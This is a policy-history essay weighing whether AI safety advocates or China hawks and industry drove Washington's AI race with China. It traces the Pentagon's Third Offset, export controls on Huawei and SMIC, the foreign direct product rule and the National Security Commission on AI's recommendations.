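# Whether AI safety advocates caused the US–China AI race or joined one already under way

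## The question and how it can be tested

Since about 2017, American politicians, officials and technology executives have increasingly treated artificial intelligence as a contest with China that the United States must win. Over roughly the same years, a fairly small set of researchers, donors and advocates gained influence in Washington. They worried mainly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including the loss of human control. They funded think tanks and placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and a few took senior posts in the White House. Some explained AI to officials in national security terms.

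These people are loosely called the AI risk community. Much of the community's money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funded much of the community's policy work. Some critics hold the community responsible for Washington's race posture, the government's settled view that it is in a contest for AI leadership and must win. Others answer that China hawks (officials, legislators and analysts who favour confronting China on security and trade) and the AI companies would have produced the same posture without the community's help.

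### Two accounts

*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, makes the accusation plainly. It calls longtermists "key players" in President Biden's October 2022 decision to restrict chip sales to China. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, which is hostile to longtermists but describes them usefully, says they are a subset of effective altruists who think humanity may either destroy itself or reach a glorious future, and who therefore put threats to its survival first. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), by the same Jacobin writer, goes further. It argues that a single think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received funding from Open Philanthropy, seemed to have steered the policy.

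The rival account has several versions, each of which could be true without the others. Heer (2025), in *Washington's Dangerous China Consensus*, describes competition with China as the one cause that still unites Democratic and Republican elites. Phenomenal World (2025) emphasizes economics, arguing that Biden completed a nationalist turn his predecessor had begun and that rivalry with China gave him political cover for expensive industrial policy. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms-race framing helps American AI firms by winning them state support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies cited China when asking for contracts and lighter regulation.

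Jacobin has since shifted its focus to the tech industry in *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026). This is not necessarily a retraction, because the 2023 article was about chip controls and the later one is about resistance to regulation, and different people may have caused each.

The two accounts can also both be partly right. Transformer emphasises industry, but it also writes that worry about AGI partly drove Biden's chip policy. It lists CSET and the RAND Corporation, both think tanks with Open Philanthropy funding, among the bodies that seem to have shaped his administration's thinking. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its own main funder. A sceptic could discount its focus on companies for that reason, but its admission about CSET and RAND is more credible because it goes against the funder's interest.

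### The argument that officials heard

The security case for AI rests on two ideas, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and decisive strategic advantage. AGI is a system that performs at or above human level across almost all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines human level as that of the most competent humans. Such a system could do AI research and build a better system, which would do better research. If this cycle ran fast enough, a lead of a few months might grow into a gap that no rival could close. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014).

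The second idea makes a race look rational, because coming second in a contest for permanent dominance is worth very little. By contrast, a country can adopt electricity late and still enjoy most of the benefits, and Transformer reports that electricity is one of the comparisons China's economic planners favour for AI. People who accept the premise of permanent dominance can still give different advice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that a healthy American lead would give researchers more time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues start from much the same fears but conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race. To test whether advisers helped cause the race, we therefore need to know what they recommended to officials, as well as whether they believed in AGI.

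International relations scholars call the step from argument to emergency policy "securitization". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde made the term central to their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they moved attention from security problems to how people construct an issue as one of survival. Somebody presents the issue as an existential threat to something worth protecting and asks for exceptional measures. Léonard and Kaunert stress that this is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it.

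In the AI case, the decisive evidence is therefore how officials responded, since a think tank's output, however alarming, shows only an attempt to persuade them. It also matters what each warning presents as being at risk. The AI risk community has warned both that AI might escape everyone's control, which makes AI a threat to humanity, and that China might get AGI first, which makes China a threat to the nation. The charge against the community concerns the warning about China.

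The 1998 book also set a high bar for success. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* quotes its criteria: an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between the parties "by breaking free of rules". Scholars dispute whether emergency action should be decisive. On the strict reading, a senator who says "race" in a hearing has only politicized AI, while a sudden ban on selling a rival a whole class of goods comes much closer to meeting the criteria.

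### Who belongs to the community

Jason Matheny clearly counts as an AI safety advocate. He researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked on chip policy in government and went on to run RAND. Three other people appear in nearly every version of the story, but it is arguable whether they count as safety advocates.

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired a national commission that urged the government to spend more on AI and keep ahead of China. He also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, a leading voice on AI catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote the paper's warning that competing powers who gamble on losing control would be playing "global Russian roulette". Counting Schmidt as a safety advocate because he co-wrote the paper would mean also counting its third author, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, who bought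 a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. He has called for tighter chip controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. He has a history as a safety advocate, but as the head of an AI company he also has a commercial stake. Aschenbrenner wrote at length about keeping superintelligence under control and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centres.

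A narrow definition of "AI safety advocate" covers only people whose main concern is AI catastrophe and whose careers or pay came from institutions set up to prevent it. Matheny fits this definition, but the other three either do not or are doubtful cases. A broad definition covers all four, because it includes anyone who accepted that world-changing AI was imminent and pushed for policies on that basis.

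The answer depends heavily on which definition is used. Under the narrow definition, the community's record consists mostly of the chip controls and some later rules under Biden, while Schmidt's commission, Anthropic's lobbying and Aschenbrenner's essay count as the work of others. Under the broad definition, the community contributed to almost everything, but "AI safety advocates caused the race" then comes close to meaning "people who took AI very seriously caused the race", which hardly anyone would deny.

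Both definitions can also be abused. Defenders can use the narrow one to exclude anyone who turned hawkish, which clears safety advocates by definition. Under the broad one, critics can count anyone who received money from safety funders. That would include OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy once gave $30 million, and even the publication that blames Silicon Valley, which Open Philanthropy also funds. The fairest approach is probably to use the narrow definition for the main verdict and note each case where the broad one would reverse it.

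### Four outcomes under one word

"Racing" covers at least four things. Race talk is the claim, in speeches, hearings and company filings, that America is in a contest and must win. Denial is policy meant to slow the rival, mainly through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods, software or technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it. Acceleration is policy meant to speed up one's own side through money, energy, procurement or lighter regulation. Military adoption is the spread of AI through the armed forces.

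AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military from economic victory, and the two goals can conflict. Someone who expects a war fought with AI will want to guard the best systems closely, while someone who wants the world to run on American technology will want to sell it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, makes the second argument against export controls. The Trump administration has emphasized winning while allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip rules as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

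Talk of a race is also easy to adopt for other purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples of people citing competition with China to argue for lighter regulation, including OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". AI safety advocates mostly want more rules for AI companies, so they are unlikely to have sought this use of the argument, though they may still have lent it credibility.

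Denying technology to a rival has a long history, so American officials did not need a theory of superintelligence to think of an embargo. During the Cold War the United States and its allies jointly withheld technology from the Soviet bloc through CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws sceptical lessons from that effort, noting that the list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement, and that the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway.

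Advocates may have determined whether a policy happened, when it happened, or what form it took, and each kind of influence also needs to be considered separately. For example, an adviser who had no effect on the decision to restrict chips might still have chosen which chips to restrict.

### Four tests

Nobody can rerun the past decade without the AI risk community. Political scientists who face this problem when studying a single event use process tracing, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The investigator lists the possible causes, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for evidence that fits one cause better than the others.

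Collier sorts clues by strength, using the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze" as his example. Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing one does not confirm it. The suspect Simpson carried a possible murder weapon, so he remains a suspect. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing one does not rule it out. In the story, someone drugs the stable boy, and the curried mutton the maid brought him is strong evidence that the plot began in his employer's household. Weaker clues are called straws in the wind. Clues that confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others are rare in social science.

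For AI policy, four tests cover most of the ground.

The timing test is whether advocates were making the argument before officials acted on it. This is a hoop test, meaning that failing it would rule out the claim that advocates caused the race, but passing it wouldn't prove the claim. It is also easy to pass. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That sequence is consistent with both accounts.

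The access test is whether the advocates could reach the people who decided. It is also a hoop test, and much of the published case against the AI risk community goes no further than access. Jacobin's 2024 article, for example, points to White House officials from CSET who were "ideally situated to dictate the contents" of the chip controls. But companies and hawks also had access, and an administration may hire people because it already agrees with them.

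The content test checks whether the decision contained something that hawks and companies would not have supplied. Such a feature could be strong evidence of the advocates' influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain clause had a 40% chance of appearing if the advocates shaped the rule and a 5% chance if they did not. Finding it would multiply the odds that they shaped the rule by eight, so someone who began at even odds should end near 89%. A general sentence about Chinese military power would be about equally likely either way, so finding one would barely change the odds. The content test mostly reveals influence over the decision's form.

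The removal test is to check what happened to the policy when the advocates were absent or had lost their access, as many of them did when Biden left office in January 2025. This is the closest we can get to an experiment, but other things change at the same time, including the president, and a policy can continue for years after the people who wrote it have left.

All four tests assume that events could have gone differently. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for evaluators of British higher education, warns that where no other outcome was plausible, there was no real choice and process tracing adds little.

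### Overdetermination

A harder difficulty remains even when the evidence is good. An outcome may be overdetermined, meaning that several causes were present and each would have sufficed. If two fires approach a house from opposite sides and either would burn it down, the house would still burn if one were removed. By the usual test, then, neither fire caused the damage, which is absurd. *Process Tracing*, a guide for students, makes the related point that the method can show that a mechanism operated in a case without proving that it was the only possible explanation.

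If hawks, protectionists and chip strategists would each have brought about the export controls on their own, the AI risk community can truthfully say that the controls would have happened without it. Each of the other groups can say the same. This argument leaves open whether any of them helped to bring about the controls, and whether they should have.

Full sufficiency on every side is an extreme, and usually the other causes would only have made the policy likely. Take another invented case, in which a policy had a 70% chance without the advocates and a 95% chance with them, and the government adopted it. The share of its probability due to them is

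$$\frac{0.95-0.70}{0.95}\approx 0.26,$$

or about 26%. In 100 imagined replays with the advocates present, the policy arrives in 95. Without them it arrives in 70. So about 25 of the 95 depended on them.

That reading assumes that the advocates never talked officials out of the policy. If they sometimes did, the same two figures are consistent with as many as 30 of the 95 having depended on them, or about 32%. The bigger uncertainty is the 70%. If it were 90%, the share would drop to 5%, and if it were 30%, the share would rise to 68%. Nobody can observe this number, and most of the dispute over the AI risk community's responsibility is about how high it was.

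The answer changes again if the advocates only brought the policy forward. Suppose it was certain to come in year five and they got it adopted in year three. At the end of year four, it exists entirely because of them, so their share is 100%. By the end of year six, it would have existed anyway, so their share is zero. Over the first ten years after its adoption, the policy is in force for two years more than it would have been, so their share is 20%. All three figures are correct, but they answer different questions, and which one matters depends on the policy. Two extra years of race talk may have little lasting effect, but they could account for most of what an export control on advanced chips ever achieves, if the rival learns to make its own.

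## Washington's turn against Chinese technology, 2014–2020

Washington's actions before the AI risk community had much influence there are the best guide to what it would have done without the community. CSET, the first large AI policy institute in Washington funded by the community, opened in early 2019. By then the Pentagon had spent more than four years trying to protect its technological lead over China and Russia, and the Trump administration had begun cutting off Chinese chipmakers. The comparison is imperfect because Jason Matheny ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, from 2015 to 2018.

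### The Pentagon looks for an edge

In September 2014 Chuck Hagel, President Obama's defence secretary, told an industry forum that China and Russia were trying to close the technology gap with the United States. American spending on military research had fallen by more than 20% since Obama took office. The full headline of The Moscow Times' *Hagel* (2014) already described the three countries as being in a "technology arms race".

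On 15 November Hagel launched what the Pentagon called the Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's larger numbers. The United States did this against the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. By 2014 other countries had guided weapons too. The Foreign Policy Association's *Hagel, Pentagon Say U.S. Falling Behind in Warfare Technology* quotes Hagel's memo to his officials: "American dominance in key warfighting domains is eroding."

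Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) gives Hagel's priorities as robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. He did not name AI, but within a year it was at the centre of the strategy. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who ran the effort, explained why at the next annual forum (US Department of Defense, *Reagan Defense Forum*). A panel of Pentagon advisers had studied autonomy, and every member believed that AI had reached an inflection point, though they could not prove it. Work wanted learning machines to respond to missiles and cyberattacks that were too fast for people to handle, software to help pilots and commanders decide, and autonomous weapons on a shared network.

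Work expected much less from AI than the theory of decisive strategic advantage does. He said it would not give the United States an enduring 40-year lead. He hoped for a temporary lead, which the country would keep by innovating faster than others could copy, and he wanted it to deter a conventional war between great powers. His argument didn't depend on AGI. Work was a former Marine artillery officer who had run the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank that had pushed hard for military robotics. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a few months before Hagel's speech, early enough to have influenced the programme, but none of the book's ideas appear in it.

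Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large attempt to put modern machine learning into use, grew out of the same thinking. Work founded it with a memo of 26 April 2017, the US Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the department had to move much faster on AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Its first task, however, was to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team began with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and soon had its software in use in that campaign.

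Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, told a conference that summer, "We are in an AI arms race." The US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* shows that he was talking about the big internet companies, not China, and that his example was Google. The Pentagon was thus already adopting AI for military use before it had settled on a single rival to justify doing so.

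### Chips and the Chinese plan

Washington's worry about Chinese computing began separately. In February 2015 the Commerce Department stopped four Chinese supercomputing institutions from buying American parts without a license because it believed they were using American chips in nuclear weapons work. This kept Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. The 2015 decision is the closest precedent for the later restrictions on AI chips, and it came four years before CSET was founded.

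A commercial complaint followed in November 2016, when Penny Pritzker, Obama's commerce secretary, criticized China's plan to spend about $150 billion on building its own semiconductor industry. In January 2017 Obama's council of science advisers warned that Chinese subsidies were distorting the market and threatening American chipmakers. The council thought the United States would mainly have to innovate faster, but it also wanted allies to tighten export controls together. It worried that America might lose an industry on which its economy and weapons depended.

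China's New Generation AI Development Plan gave American officials a document to cite. The State Council dated it 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Less than two months after its release, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and American writers have quoted the plan and his remark together ever since.

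The plan alarmed Washington, but American policy on military AI predated it. In his preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military AI that CNAS published in November 2017, Paul Scharre called AI a rapidly intensifying area of strategic competition and listed the American moves first. The Pentagon had already made AI a major part of its plan to restore its dominance, and the Obama administration had published a national AI research strategy in October 2016, nine months before China's plan.

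President Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2017 described China and Russia as challengers to American power and named AI among the technologies the country should prioritize. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) notes that the National Defense Strategy of January 2018 also identified AI as a key technology. Both documents listed AI alongside other technologies, and neither presented it as the one that would decide the contest.

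In August 2018, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave American export controls a permanent legal basis. They had rested on emergency powers for years because the old statute had lapsed. The act also required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed control, and AI was among the candidates the department put out for public comment that November. In GZERO Media's *The US, China, and chips*, Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls at Commerce for part of Trump's first term, credits the act with moving AI to the forefront of the department's work. She gave that interview years later, when AI chips were already a prominent issue, so she may be overstating how much AI mattered at the time.

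### The measures against Chinese firms

The administration's main tool was the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations. Exporting American goods to them requires a license, which officials can routinely refuse.

The Commerce Department added Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, to its Entity List in October 2018, arguing that the company's new factory threatened the survival of American firms that supplied the armed forces. Days later, the Justice Department charged Jinhua with stealing trade secrets from the American chipmaker Micron. A judge eventually found the company not guilty, but it had long since lost access to the American equipment it needed.

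Huawei, the telecommunications company, followed in May 2019. Officials justified the listing by alleging that Huawei had violated American sanctions on Iran. Outside experts suspected a wider purpose, according to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*. Huawei was selling 5G equipment around the world, and Washington feared that Chinese spies and saboteurs could use it.

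In 2018 the Trump administration began lobbying the Netherlands to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. A factory without them has great difficulty making the most advanced chips. The Dutch government had licensed the sale, but it let the license lapse in mid-2019 and did not renew it.

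The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, a month before Trump left office, citing the company's ties to the Chinese military. It would normally refuse licenses for equipment needed only to make chips of 10 nanometres or smaller, and would consider other requests case by case.

The stated reasons were therefore fair trade for Jinhua, sanctions evasion (with espionage as a background concern) for Huawei, and military modernization for SMIC. Stated reasons can be pretexts, and Huawei's listing probably served purposes beyond Iran policy, but the suspected hidden motives were also traditional. WIRED, which gives AGI considerable weight in explaining the Biden administration's later actions, concludes that Trump's measures "didn't require visions of advanced AI to make sense in Washington". Nikakhtar did connect chips with AI, but she was worried about surveillance,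 repression and the Chinese army.

### How an American rule reaches a Taiwanese factory

Huawei's listing left a large gap because the Taiwanese company TSMC could keep supplying the many phone chips that Huawei designed itself. Export law covered goods leaving the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and foreign goods in which controlled American parts made up more than a set share of the value, usually 25% for sales to China. The chips TSMC made for Huawei contained almost nothing American, so the law did not cover them.

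To close the gap, the administration used the foreign-produced direct product rule. This rule applies American export law to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The product must also be going to a destination or customer that the rule covers.

Nearly every advanced chip factory in the world uses machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and nearly every chip designer uses American software. If regulators specify those tools, almost any advanced chip can meet the rule's production condition. The rule's scope then depends almost entirely on which customers and destinations they choose.

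Until 2020, the foreign direct product rule applied only to sensitive products. It was meant to keep American know-how out of an adversary's weapons, even when a foreign factory built them. In May 2020 the Commerce Department wrote a version for Huawei alone, covering chips that Huawei had designed and that foreign factories made with American tools on the department's control list. Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other companies, so in August the department extended the rule to any chip made with those tools if Huawei was a party to the sale. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September. Its factories could not run without American machines, and defying the rule would have put its supply of them at risk.

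Kevin Wolf, who had worked on export controls under Obama, told WIRED that the Huawei version of the rule covered items that were not sensitive, were not on any control list and "had nothing to do with any AI". He recalled that everybody expected this novel use to be the last, but Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, said his department ended up "using it like candy".

The Huawei episode showed that regulators could rewrite the customer condition at will and that foreign factories would comply. In October 2022, the Biden administration roughly replaced "Huawei" with "China", and "any chip" with "chips above a certain performance", to produce a ban covering a whole country. Without some such rule, TSMC could have manufactured powerful AI chips for Chinese designers despite a ban on American exports. Trump's officials had thus built and tested an essential part of the later policy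 for reasons unrelated to AGI.

### What the AI risk community was saying

Much of the community's published work from these years warns against racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people were increasingly describing AI as a race. They accepted that real changes lay behind the talk, including China's plan and companies' competition for scarce researchers, but argued that both the talk and an actual race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he belongs to the community even on the narrow definition. His view has since hardened, and Rendall and colleagues quote his later conclusion that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence is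 "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) also passed on the advice of Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, to stop framing AGI as a winner-take-all race. Baum reasoned that a race implies a winner, whereas rushing and neglecting safety would probably produce a very unsafe AGI. The review criticized the growing talk of an "arms race", which went against the experts' recommendations. It also stated, in May 2018, "It could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist."

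Some security analysts outside the community shared these doubts. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a nuclear device. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the arms race story misread the risks and created new ones. Work had once led CNAS, so these reports suggest that the defence establishment was not united in favour of racing.

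The critics' strongest evidence from this period is *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 132-page study that Harvard's Belfer Center published in July 2017. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it on behalf of Matheny at IARPA. They argued that AI could transform national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, and they studied how the government had managed earlier transformative technologies. Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017) quotes the three goals they proposed: "preserving U.S. technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk".

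The later dispute concerns the first and third of those goals, preserving American leadership and preventing catastrophe. Allen and Chan saw no contradiction between them, and they wanted the government to consider which uses of AI it should try to restrict by treaty. But an official could easily adopt the goal of leadership and ignore the rest, since leadership was already Pentagon policy and nobody in the department was responsible for catastrophic risk from AI. The study presented the comparison with nuclear weapons to a security audience, and it had the backing of someone who worried mainly about AI catastrophe, but it did not call for an embargo on China.

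It is hard to establish how many people read the study, but the defence press noticed it within days. The Washington Times (2017) covered it in August, mentioning both robot assassins and the study's warning that superintelligence might threaten humanity's existence. Allen, a co-author, later worked on strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he was in a position to act on the study. It therefore reached people outside Matheny's agency, but neither the press coverage nor Allen's job shows that it changed a decision.

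The community's warning against racing, made in Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, went mainly to academics. The paper shared the best paper prize at a conference on AI ethics, and the copy on SSRN, a site for academic papers, has been downloaded 444 times. That figure undercounts its readers, because the copy went up only in September 2019 and other free copies exist. A study that put American leadership first went to people who worked in defence, so officials who heard anything from the community in 2017 were more likely to have heard the case for American leadership.

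By the end of the decade, the community's money was funding arguments in Washington both for cooperation with China on AI safety and for restricting its access to technology. *Mainframes*, a later CSET study of how people frame AI, cites a December 2019 CSET paper on "pragmatic engagement" among the great powers over AI safety. In April 2020, Saif Khan, also at CSET, called for controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for the best chips.

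### Applying the timing test

The Third Offset, the supercomputer restrictions, the Obama-era chip warnings and Project Maven all came before the Belfer study. There is no sign that anyone in the AI safety community was urging officials to race China when Hagel and Work began the Third Offset. The timing therefore contradicts the claim that advocates started the Pentagon's pursuit of AI or its fear of falling behind China.

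The content of the 2018 and 2019 measures shows no sign of influence from AI safety advocates, although the timing allows for it. Matheny was in government until 2018 and the study was in circulation, so on a generous reading the advocates' ideas could have reached the officials responsible. But one case concerned stolen memory-chip designs and another concerned sanctions on Iran, and officials would have had the same grounds for both if they had never heard of AGI.

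CSET's influence on the measures of 2020 is harder to judge. Khan's paper appeared a month before the first Huawei version of the direct product rule and eight months before SMIC's listing. But the administration had been lobbying the Dutch over chipmaking machines since 2018, before CSET opened, and it had listed Huawei a year before Khan wrote. CSET was developing an argument for restricting chipmaking tools, which officials had already started to do.

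The broad definition of an AI safety advocate makes only a small difference here. It would include Eric Schmidt, who began chairing a Pentagon advisory board on innovation in 2016 and so had access while Work was preparing Maven. But he took that post well over a year after Hagel's speech, and he was arguing then that the Pentagon was bad at software.

Even without the advocates, the United States had a close to 100% chance of adopting AI for its military, talking about a technology race with China and punishing individual Chinese tech companies. By the earlier arithmetic, the advocates' share of the responsibility for those policies up to 2020 is close to zero.

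### What the measures left alone

This estimate does not automatically apply to what followed, because the policy of 2020 was narrower than the one that critics blame on the community. It targeted individual organizations. Jinhua, Huawei, SMIC and the supercomputing centres each went on a list for something officials said they had done or might do. Even the direct product rule, the most aggressive tool, covered only one company and its affiliates.

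Washington's aim was also limited. According to WIRED, American officials had tried for years to keep China one or two generations behind in semiconductors. A new generation of chip manufacturing arrives roughly every two years, so the intended lag was perhaps two to four years. SMIC's listing fit that aim, since the company could still hope to buy tools for making older kinds of chip.

None of the measures was meant to limit how much computing power China as a whole could use for AI. In December 2020, a Chinese internet company that had no known military ties and was not on any list could still order as many of Nvidia's best AI chips as it could pay for.

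## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

While the Trump administration was restricting Chinese companies one at a time, Congress asked for a strategy for AI as a whole. In March 2018 Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging military threats, introduced a bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress included the commission in that year's defence act, which Trump signed in August. CSET had not yet opened when Stefanik introduced her bill.

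Congress directed the commission to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security, according to NSCAI's *The Final Report*. A body with that mandate was unlikely to advise slowing down. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, describes the effort as a drive from the start to secure American leadership in a struggle with rival powers. However, Congress also asked the commission to consider the risks of military AI, including the risk that it could escalate conflicts.

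### The fifteen members

Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and the vice chair was Robert Work, who had run the Third Offset and founded Project Maven.

Four members were executives at companies that sold cloud computing to the government: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed investment fund, and Gilman Louie had been its first chief executive. Katharina McFarland had managed weapons buying at the Pentagon, and Mignon Clyburn had been a telecommunications regulator. Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths and William Mark came from universities and research institutes. The last member, Jason Matheny, was running CSET.

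On the narrow definition, one of the fifteen commissioners belonged to the AI risk community. Horvitz comes closest to being a second. He had organized a panel of AI scientists in 2008 and 2009 that discussed loss of control, and in 2015 he signed an open letter about keeping AI beneficial. But that year he also said he did not expect people to lose control of AI, and he had spent most of his career at Microsoft. Counting Horvitz and Schmidt would bring the total to three.

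The commissioners approved the final report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), so Matheny's vote made no difference to the outcome. But they had reached their recommendations by consensus, which can give a well-prepared member a lot of influence over subjects the others know less about. Consensus also means Matheny endorsed the whole report, including the parts about winning.

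### What the commission recommended

The commission submitted its *Final Report* on 1 March 2021. The executive summary warns that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, and urges the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". Most of the report's recommendations follow from this view of AI as a race.

The commissioners wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. They wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, roughly the fivefold increase that Transformer reports. They also wanted it to be ready to use AI in combat by that year. Their other proposals included a technology council led by the vice president, a government academy for digital staff and easier immigration for skilled workers.

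In its March 2021 executive summary, 19 months before the October 2022 chip controls, the commission called for the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in chips. Jacobin's 2023 article wrongly places this sentence in a 2019 report and cites it as evidence that longtermists had been working on the policy for three years before the controls. Officials had already been trying for years to keep China one or two generations behind, so the commission's goal was not new.

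The plan for achieving it combined subsidies for American factories with restrictions on the machines that China needed for its own. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt "presumptive denial" for China on two kinds of lithography machine, meaning that they would refuse a license unless the applicant could show good reason to grant it. One was the extreme ultraviolet type, which Trump's officials had already pressed the Dutch to withhold. The other was an older type, argon fluoride immersion, whose better models can still make chips at 16 nanometres and below. The commissioners expected this to keep China from developing cutting-edge factories and to make its existing machines harder to repair.

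They were much more cautious about restricting the chips themselves. They warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably do substantial damage to the American industry and could leave the country less competitive overall. For the most powerful AI chips, they proposed only that sellers certify that the buyer would not use them for designated human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance, and report their sales to China every quarter. Under these rules, a Chinese internet company with no military ties could have kept buying Nvidia's best chips.

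### AGI, safety and talks with China

The executive summary does not mention AGI, and none of the report's 16 chapters is devoted to it. The nearest thing to the theory of decisive strategic advantage is a remark that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". That is consistent with a belief in runaway self-improvement, but a technology investor without that belief could have written it too.

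The commission's report discusses safety in a chapter on "justified confidence". The commissioners wanted more research on making AI robust and reliable, and more testing at the Pentagon, because they thought commanders would not adopt unpredictable systems and Congress would not fund them. The AI risk community had argued for similar research for a different reason, which was its fear that a powerful system could escape control. The commission argued that safety would make it easier to use AI widely, and its argument did not imply that anyone should hold back a system that works.

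The report is less hostile to China than its language about winning suggests. The commission wanted the United States to affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It proposed talks with rivals about how AI might destabilize a crisis, but rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. Another chapter of NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* proposes a regular dialogue with China on science and technology. The commissioners also opposed ending all joint research and technology trade, which Klein emphasized in her South China Morning Post report.

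### What became of the recommendations

Congress never created the vice president's council or the digital academy, which were among the largest proposals. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer was still urging Congress to reach the $32 billion target. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but that was well short of a five-fold rise.

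The commission's proposals on chips fared better. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for the industry and a 25% tax credit for new factories, though the commission had asked for 40%. But Congress had already authorized the subsidy programme in January 2021, two months before the final report, so the commission was supporting an effort already well under way. Its proposal to restrict chipmaking equipment largely became policy from October 2022.

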